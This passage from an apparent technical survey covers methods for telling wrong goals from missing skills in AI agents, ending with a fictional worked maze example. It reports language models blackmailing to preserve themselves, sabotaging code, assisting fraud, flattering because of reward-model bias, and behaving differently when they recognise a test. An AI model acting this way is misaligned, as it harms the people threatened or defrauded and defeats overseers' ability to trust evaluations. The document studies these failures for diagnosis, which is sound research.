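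Kutasov and colleagues considered three causes: rewards that encouraged the behaviour, bad generalisation from training on other tasks, and a gap in safety training. They think the gap is the most likely cause. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations without tools, and they think that in the new setting the model fell back on what it had learned from text, including stories about badly behaved AIs. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, though the stories were not about blackmail. Misbehaviour also kept falling during reinforcement learning, but that run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the effect of rewards for other tasks.

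One of their experiments resembles an intervention on a spurious feature. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to ordinary safety conversations, although the tools were useless for the task. Scores on the dilemmas then improved faster. If the model had learned to associate safe behaviour with conversations without tools, this change would weaken the association.

The blackmail cases fit part of the definition of a goal failure. The model finds the compromising email, works out whom to threaten and explains why, so it has kept its skills after the shift. Its goal is less clear. In one example, the system prompt gives it the goal of serving American interests, and it reasons that it must survive to do so. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that it treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story. If so, its behaviour depends on a belief that the scenario is fiction, which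 is true in these tests. Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which we would not expect if it had a fixed goal of survival.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds cases in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Together, these results are strong evidence that such failures also occur outside games. Nobody has yet shown that a single proxy goal predicts a deployed language model's choices across many new situations, as Brown and Young's preference scores predicted the choices of their maze agents.

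### Systematic and erratic errors

A tester who can't name a rival goal can still ask whether a model fails in the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into two parts:

```
error  =  bias²  +  variance

error-incoherence  =  variance / error
```

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by retraining a model many times. Hägele's team instead kept each model fixed and sampled at least 30 answers to every question. In some tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They associate bias with consistent pursuit of a wrong objective and variance with accidents.

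The table applies their squared-error version, which gave similar results to their main one, to a question with four options where A is correct.

| Answers over many samples | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C and D equally often | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

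The most accurate model has the highest error-incoherence, because the measure is a share of the error and not an amount.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down. In all of them, errors became more erratic as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, but difficulty did not fully explain the pattern. When the team split the samples for each question at the median length, the longer half was more erratic and about as accurate.

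Size had less consistent effects. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest ones, it stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails on complex tasks, it is likely to be behaving inconsistently rather than pursuing a stable goal.

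The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that bias from inability differs from bias from unwillingness. It argues that the small networks in the imitation experiment were biased because they could not follow the path, and that a rock would count as perfectly coherent by the paper's measure. It also argues that larger models were no more erratic than smaller ones in most of the experiments. A reply on the paper's behalf accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications.

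The software tasks show why the objection about ability is decisive for diagnosis. Suppose a program passes a particular unit test in a fraction *p* of runs. Its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence is *p*. An agent that always fails because it can't write the function scores zero, and so does one that always fails because it is pursuing something else. Consistent error therefore does not imply a goal, because a missing skill or a false belief could equally cause it.

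Erratic error does not rule out a goal either. Before reinforcement learning, the model that answered as Alice or Bob gave very different answers to the same question, but each followed one of two exact rules. If Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in 22 per cent of runs of every dilemma, 78 per cent of its error would have counted as variance, even if it carried out a sensible plan whenever it chose blackmail. Before averaging the failed runs, a tester should therefore group them by what the model did.

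The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives for their tasks matched the intended ones reasonably well, and most of the questions involved no rival goal. Resampling is still a useful first step, because it shows whether there is a repeated failure to explain. Averaging several answers reduces variance without affecting bias, so an error that remains after averaging is worth examining with the more demanding tests.

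### Invariance in reward models

Developers seldom write a language model's reward by hand. Instead, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. If it also scores flattery higher, an agent that flatters users is doing what training rewarded. The fault is then in the reward, whereas a goal failure, as defined here, starts from a correct reward. It therefore makes sense to test the reward model before blaming the agent. A tester with access to the reward model can change one feature of an answer and compare the scores.

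*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives a small example of a reward model with the wrong target. Each question lists five foods, four from one category and one from another, and the task is to find the odd one out. If the four are always fruits in training, "choose the odd one out" and "choose whatever is not a fruit" earn the same reward. On other categories, a model trained this way often did no better than chance (20 per cent). A model trained with the paper's method, DIAL, which also uses unlabelled examples from the new category, learned the intended rule.

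Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add an invariance penalty for a spurious feature that someone has named, such as length. They sort answers into groups by length and penalise differences between the groups' scores:

```
minimise    error in predicting people's preferences
          + λ · Σ over pairs of length groups
                (distance between their score distributions)
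```

One of their datasets tests for flattery. The user suggests an answer, and "Yes, you are right" opens the preferred response in 80 per cent of pairs and the rejected one in the rest. They report that the method reduced this bias and biases related to length, irrelevant concepts and demographic groups. But a reward that ignores length is guaranteed to have the same score distribution across lengths only if length is unrelated to quality. If longer answers are better, the penalty removes some information about quality. The researchers also tried applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, which allows length and quality to be correlated.

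Edited pairs provide a more direct test. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on pairs that differ only in irrelevant ways and are labeled as ties. Adding these pairs made the models more robust than training only on changes to relevant qualities. The paper warns that relevant and irrelevant features can affect each other. For example, adding a missing step to a proof also makes it longer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) instead divides the reward model's internal features into causal and non-causal ones and aims to make scores depend only on the causal ones.

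Wang, Yao and colleagues apply the idea to the agent's training. Their environments are different wordings of the same underlying request, and they start from the V-REx penalty on differences in error. Suppose a model has an error of 0.1 on multiple-choice versions, which a program can mark reliably, and 0.5 on open-ended ones, which another model has to judge. The penalty falls if the second error drops, but also if the first one rises. Their method, AIR, avoids this by treating the multiple-choice error as a fixed target:

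```
penalty  =  Σ over open-ended wordings
            (error on this wording − multiple-choice error, held fixed)²
```

It also lowers open-ended scores that are better than the multiple-choice ones, on the assumption that the model has fooled the judge. Across safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the paper reports gains of 12.71 per cent in accuracy on groups of familiar wordings and 33.49 per cent in consistency on unfamiliar ones.

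The same matched wordings would be useful for diagnosis. If a model picks the safe option in the multiple-choice version but takes the unsafe action in the open-ended one, it can at least tell safe from unsafe when the options are listed. It may still have failed to notice that it had a choice when they weren't.

### When the model recognises the test

All these comparisons assume that the tester knows what differs between environments. A language model may also respond to signs that it is in a test:

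```
tester's assumption:   action = policy(situation)
possible reality:      action = policy(situation, signs of a test)
```

The second formula is just as stable as the first because the network is frozen. But if every batch of scenarios looks like a test, the second input never varies, and no invariance method can detect its influence, just as none could separate the coin from the wall in CoinRun's original levels. A model could refuse to blackmail anyone in a thousand varied scenarios and still blackmail someone in real use. If some batches look more like tests than others, ICP may reject every set of features that leaves recognition out, and the tester would then at least know that something is missing.

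Barzdukas and colleagues built a version of this problem using dates. Each of three characters answers questions up to a cut-off year and refuses later ones. After the first stage of training, the model mostly followed the 2024 cut-off. Training on 2025 questions moved it to the 2025 cut-off in 81 per cent of cases, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 cut-off in 96 per cent. Its accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero because, by design, none of the characters answered them. Someone who tested only the current year would have thought each update had fixed the model.

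Models increasingly recognise tests. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the reasons reliable testing before release has become harder. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models. The model also appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations. The effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

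Some test results are already unusable because models recognise that they are being tested. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld full results for its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model often said it was being tested. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 was one of two released models trained on near-copies of such tests. That training may have helped it recognise them, though the timing alone doesn't establish this. A related post on training methods, *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, warns that models often learn to show a trait only when patterns from the training data are present, so researchers can misread how well a trait generalises if they don't control the difference between training and test prompts.

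A tester can estimate how recognising a test affects a model's behaviour by making the same scenarios more or less realistic. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of the runs where it recognises a test and 20 per cent of those where it does not. Its overall misbehaviour rate will be 3.8 per cent in a batch where it recognises 90 per cent of the tests, and 11 per cent where it recognises half. Plotting misbehaviour against recognition and extending the line to zero recognition gives the 20 per cent rate. This works only if changing the realism affects misbehaviour in no other way, and if the tester can measure recognition even when the model doesn't mention it.

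The model's internal representations could help with both conditions. A probe might detect recognition that the model doesn't state in its output, and an edit that removes this signal would change how the model represents the situation without changing the scenario's wording. The tester would first have to check the edit on familiar cases, as with the maze agent.

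## A worked diagnosis with numbers

This case is fictional, and its numbers are only meant to be plausible. An agent learned to collect a coin in a room with three arms. In every training room, the coin lay at the end of the right arm, next to a tall painted marker. Low inner walls varied from room to room, so the agent often had to find a way around them. It collected nearly every coin in training, but it gets little reward now that it works in rooms where the coin and the marker are often apart. The agent's network is frozen and has no memory.

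The tester puts the coin in one arm, the marker in another and nothing in the third, and shuffles them between episodes. Each episode ends when the agent reaches the end of an arm. In 90 episodes, the agent chooses the marker 78 times, the coin 6 times and the empty arm 6 times. A reference agent trained on shuffled rooms gets the coin in 85 of the 90, so the rooms are solvable.

### Scoring the rival explanations

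Each explanation becomes a rule that gives every arm a probability. The rule's log-likelihood is the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the arms the agent chose. Values closer to zero mean a better fit, and a gap of 1 means one rule makes the agent's choices about 2.7 times as probable as the other does.

```
random choice:   1/3 for every arm
marker-seeker:   p for the marker,  (1 − p)/2 for each other arm
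coin-avoider:    q for the coin,    (1 − q)/2 for each other arm

marker-seeker at its best p:
    78 × log(78/90) + 12 × log(6/90)  =  −43.7
```

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) recommends the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) as a simple way to compare such rules. The BIC is −2 times the log-likelihood, plus log(90) = 4.5 for each number fitted to the 90 choices, and lower is better. The added term penalizes extra fitted numbers, because a rule with one adjustable number per choice would fit the data perfectly without being able to predict new choices.

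| Explanation | Best fit | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the marker | Marker 87% of the time | −43.7 | 91.8 |
| Avoids the coin | Coin 7% of the time | −80.3 | 165.0 |
| Chooses at random | Nothing to fit | −98.9 | 197.8 |
| Seeks the coin | Coin 33% of the time | −98.9 | 202.3 |
| Always goes right, with slips | Right arm 33% of the time | −98.9 | 202.3 |

Random choice would pick the coin a third of the time, and an agent that picks it less often than that counts as a coin-avoider, not a coin-seeker. This agent picked it less than a third of the time, so the best-fitting coin-seeker is one that chooses at random. The hypothesis that the agent always goes right also fails, because it entered each arm exactly 30 times.

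The comparison only ranks the rules on the list, so Wilson and Collins also advise simulating each rule to see whether it reproduces the results. A simulated coin-avoider would reach the marker about 42 times in 90, give or take 5, far below the agent's 78. Splitting the results by arm also helps. The agent chose the marker in 26 of the 30 episodes with it on the left, 27 of 30 with it in the middle and 25 of 30 with it on the right, so its preference doesn't depend on the side. If it did, the tester should add a side bias to every rule. In one of Wilson and Collins' simulations, leaving out such a bias distorted all the other estimates.

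### Why the room needs a third arm

Suppose the room had only two arms, one with the coin and one with the marker, and the agent chose the marker 84 times out of 90. The best-fitting marker-seeker and the best-fitting coin-avoider would both choose the marker with probability 84/90 and the coin with probability 6/90. Both would have a log-likelihood of −22.0, and they would tie however many episodes the tester ran. The empty arm separates them because a coin-avoider would choose it as often as the marker.

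Brown and Young used a similar reference point in their preference scores. They added "no goal" as an extra competitor and set its score to zero, so an object's score shows whether the agent pursues it at all, as well as whether the agent prefers it to the object beside it.

The empty arm also shows how often the agent reaches a place by accident, as the invisible coin did in the CoinRun experiments. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin always on the right still got a displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a simple baseline agent. In the three-armed room, the agent reached the coin no more often than it reached the empty arm.

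So far, when the marker and the coin are both present, only the marker attracts the agent. A habit, a wrong goal or a false belief could each explain this, and the agent may also lack a skill.

### Blocking the direct route

An agent could reach the marker by always stepping towards it on the screen. To test for this, the tester puts a wall across the mouth of the marker's arm and leaves a gap that the agent can reach only by first moving away from the marker. In 60 episodes, the agent reaches the marker 51 times, ends in another arm 4 times and pushes against the wall until time runs out 5 times. A scripted agent that always steps towards the marker gets stuck in 54 of the 60. Stepping towards the marker is therefore a poor explanation of the agent's behaviour, while "reach the marker" predicts it even when the agent has to take a different route.

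If the agent had failed, the result would have been much less clear, because failing a detour may mean only that the agent cannot plan one. In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) compared 18 people, 9 rats and several kinds of simulated agent in a maze with a hidden goal and barriers that changed every ten trials. "Model-free" agents, which store how good each action has proved but keep no map, often failed when the new route led away from the goal, even though their stored values had been optimal for reaching that goal in the open maze. The agent in our example was trained on many layouts, which makes the test fairer.

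Psychologists usually test for habits with a different method, outcome devaluation. They make an action's outcome worthless and see whether the action stops. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes testing AI agents this way, either by setting the reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. It warns that an agent can solve such simple tasks in many ways, so its behaviour alone reveals little about which one it uses.

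In the three-armed room, the method would mistake the agent's behavior for a habit. The agent keeps choosing the marker in the shuffled rooms even though the marker already brings no reward there, but a frozen network without memory can't learn that it has become worthless. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes the same error in research on people, where a devaluation that doesn't work properly makes goal-directed actions look like habits.

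### Offering the coin alone

Next the tester removes the marker and puts the coin in one arm, leaving the other two empty. In 60 episodes the agent chooses the coin 41 times and the empty arms 10 and 9 times. Random choice would select the coin about 20 times, with a standard deviation of about 4. The agent can therefore pick out a coin and walk to it, at least when the other arms are empty.

This is more than we would expect from the first test. If each object attracted the agent by a fixed amount, as in Brown and Young's scores, the coin should have done no better here than an empty arm, because it did no better in the shuffled rooms. The agent must respond to the coin differently when the marker is present. It may like coins a little but pursue the marker whenever there is one, or it may want the coin and take the marker as a sign of where the coin is. A simple loss of skill is now unlikely,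 but a wrong goal and a false belief are both still possible.

### Tuning a copy

The tester then trains copies to fetch the coin in shuffled rooms with the marker present, stopping at a success rate of 90 per cent, a threshold set in advance. For comparison, the tester gives the same training to an untrained network and to one that has already learned to walk to a lit floor tile in the same rooms but has never seen a coin or a marker.

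| Starting point | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Copy of the suspect agent | 60,000 |
| Agent that walks to lit tiles | 400,000 |
| Fresh network | 1,500,000 |

The copy needs 4 per cent as many steps as the fresh network. In the stricter comparison, it needs 15 per cent as many as the tile agent, which can already walk. The agent therefore meets Shah and colleagues' requirement that it be capable of the intended task. These results do not show whether the agent has a wrong goal or a false belief, because brief training on displaced coins would correct either.

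### Keeping the coin in view

In the shuffled rooms the agent can see the coin at the start, but the inner walls often hide it once the agent moves, while the marker is tall enough to stay in view. An agent without memory might well lose track of the coin and head for where coins have always been. So the tester lowers the walls to keep the coin visible and runs another 60 episodes with both objects and an empty arm.

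Each explanation now makes a prediction with no free parameters. If the agent's goal is the marker, it should choose the marker 87 per cent of the time, as before. If its goal is the coin and it had merely lost sight of it, it should choose the coin about 68 per cent of the time, as it did when the coin was alone. The agent chooses the marker 49 times, the coin 6 times and the empty arm 5 times.

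| Explanation | Predicted share for marker, coin and empty arm | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Goal is the marker | 87%, 7%, 7% | −36.8 |
| Random choice | 33% each | −65.9 |
| Goal is the coin, which it had lost sight of | 16%, 68%, 16% | −101.8 |

The diagnosis is a wrong goal. If the agent had switched to the coin in about 40 of these episodes, the diagnosis would have been a false belief, and giving the agent memory or a better view might have been enough to fix it.

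The agent may still see the coin clearly but falsely believe that the marker gives the reward. No choice between visible objects can distinguish this belief from wanting the marker. Either way, the fix for this agent would be to train it in rooms where the marker and the coin are apart.

### When all three arms come out equal

Suppose the first test had given 31 markers, 29 coins and 30 empty arms. The marker-seeker and the coin-avoider would both score −98.85, and random choice would score −98.88. Random choice would have the better BIC by about 4.5 points because it has no parameters to fit.

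Calling a result "random" describes it without explaining it. Wilson and Collins simulated five rules for choosing between two slot machines, then checked which rule best fitted each set of results. When the rules were noisy, random responding was always the best fit for the results it had produced. But it had produced only 54 per cent of the results it fitted best, because noisy versions of the other rules can look random too.

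The agent may be unable to tell a coin from an empty arm, or it may see the difference and not respond to it. Agents of the indifferent kind exist. Among the hundred that Ramanauskas and Şimşek first trained to reach a yellow line, several had no preference between the red line and the yellow gem but still reached one of them quickly. Speed is worth checking here as well. The agent takes 13 steps on average to reach the end of an arm, against 12 for the shortest route and 90 for random movement, so it can still walk. (The tester should look at the median too. Ramanauskas and Şimşek point out that an agent that gets stuck in a minority of levels could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4.)

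Tuning is the remaining option because the other tests don't help much. The agent chooses a lone coin in 21 of 60 episodes and a coin that stays in view in 19 of 60. These rates fit both explanations. Blocking a route is pointless when the agent has no known destination.

The tester decides beforehand that needing fewer than 100,000 steps will count as evidence that the agent already had the skill, needing more than 300,000 as evidence that it lacked the skill, and anything in between as undecided. Five copies need between 340,000 and 430,000 steps, about the same as the tile agent, which had never seen a coin. Lack of reward cannot explain the slow learning, because the copies reached the coin in about a third of their episodes from the start. The tester therefore diagnoses a capability failure. The agent probably learned to go right in rooms that looked exactly like its training rooms,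 and never learned to pick out a coin.

If the copies had needed only 50,000 steps, the tester would have concluded that the skill was there all along. A score near zero does not prove that a skill is gone. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes language models that seemed to lose the ability to write stories with a twist after further training. Their scores fell close to zero, but a little training in the opposite direction restored the ability.

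Quick learning could also mean that the tuning taught the skill. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the type of training does not show whether this happened. Good demonstrations can teach a model something it could not have produced, and rewards may only amplify what it could already do. Many of Brown and Young's agents did worse when their goal object changed and then recovered rapidly. Some showed no drop, because the new object shared a feature with things they already pursued. A copy might therefore learn to fetch coins quickly because it already follows something else that is round or yellow.

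A convincing result of 50,000 steps would rule out a missing skill, but it would not establish a goal failure, because the tester would still not have found anything that the agent pursues. The tester would then put other objects in the arms to see whether the agent pursues any of them.

### When the coin and the marker never part

In a third version, the tester can't build rooms and has only logs from two batches of 1,000 episodes. The coin is always in the same arm as the marker. This agent follows the coin, but it earns little in its new rooms because they have gaps it can't jump, so the correct verdict is a capability failure.

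The logs come from older rooms without gaps. The coin and marker are in the right-hand arm in 80 per cent of the first batch and 20 per cent of the second, and otherwise equally often in the other two arms. The agent goes to the correct arm 95 per cent of the time. A program read the positions from saved images. It always records the marker's position correctly, but it records the small coin in a wrong arm 10 per cent of the time.

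| When the log puts this in the right arm | Agent goes right, first batch | Agent goes right, second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 95% | 95% |
| Coin | 94% | 78% |

The link between the marker and the agent's choice is identical in both batches. The link between the recorded coin and the choice changes, because more of the "right arm" readings are mistakes when the coin is seldom there. ICP therefore rejects the coin alone. It also rejects the empty set, since the agent goes right in 77 per cent of the first batch and 21 per cent of the second. It accepts the marker alone and the marker with the coin. The marker is the only variable in both accepted sets, so ICP reports it as a cause of the agent's choices.

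That is false. ICP's usual limit on errors does not apply here because it assumes that the true causes are among the recorded variables, and the log contains only a faulty reading of the coin's position. A tester who believed the result would conclude that the agent had the wrong goal and order training with separated coins, but the agent would still fall into the gaps afterwards.

If the coin were recorded perfectly, the coin alone would also pass and ICP would return no cause, as Peters and colleagues intended. But IRM has to return some predictor, and one that relies entirely on the marker would meet its criterion as well as one that relies on the coin.

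The two batches differ greatly, but in both, the marker is in the right arm whenever the coin is. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the variety of environments by how far the average of a spurious feature shifts between them while the true features stay the same. The paper proves that when this measure is zero, as it is here, the true features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When the measure is above zero, the amount of data needed falls as it grows. In one setting the paper analyses, doubling the measure cuts the data needed to a quarter, so a few batches that differ greatly by this measure can be more useful than many similar ones.

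A tester can check for this problem before running any method by counting the episodes in which the coin and the marker are in different arms. Here the count is 0 out of 2,000. Thirty episodes in shuffled rooms would have been more useful than the whole log, because an agent that follows the coin would choose the coin in about 28 of them.

### From results to verdicts

| Pattern of results | Verdict it supports | Most likely mistake |
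|---|---|---|
| Prefers the marker, takes detours to it, learns to fetch the coin quickly, and keeps choosing the marker with the coin in view | Wrong goal | Overlooking a belief that the marker itself pays |
| Prefers the marker until the coin stays in view, then chooses the coin | False belief | Overlooking that the change also made the coin more conspicuous |
| Prefers the marker but pushes against a wall in the way | Habit of moving towards the marker | Mistaking an inability to plan detours for a habit |
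| Enters the same arm wherever the objects are | Habit of going one way | Leaving the arms unshuffled, so that the habit looks like a goal |
| Chooses the marker and the empty arm equally often, and the coin rarely | Avoids the coin | Using a two-armed room, where this looks like seeking the marker |
| Prefers the marker, ignores a lone coin, and learns to fetch it slowly | Mixture of wrong goal and missing skill | Stopping after the choice test and repairing only the goal |
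| Chooses all three arms equally and learns to fetch the coin slowly | Lost or missing skill | Blaming skill when the copy rarely met a reward |
| Chooses all three arms equally and learns to fetch the coin quickly | Skill present, goal unknown | Crediting the agent with a skill that the tuning taught |
| Coin and marker always together, and an invariance method names the marker | Undecided | Treating a stable feature as the one the agent follows |
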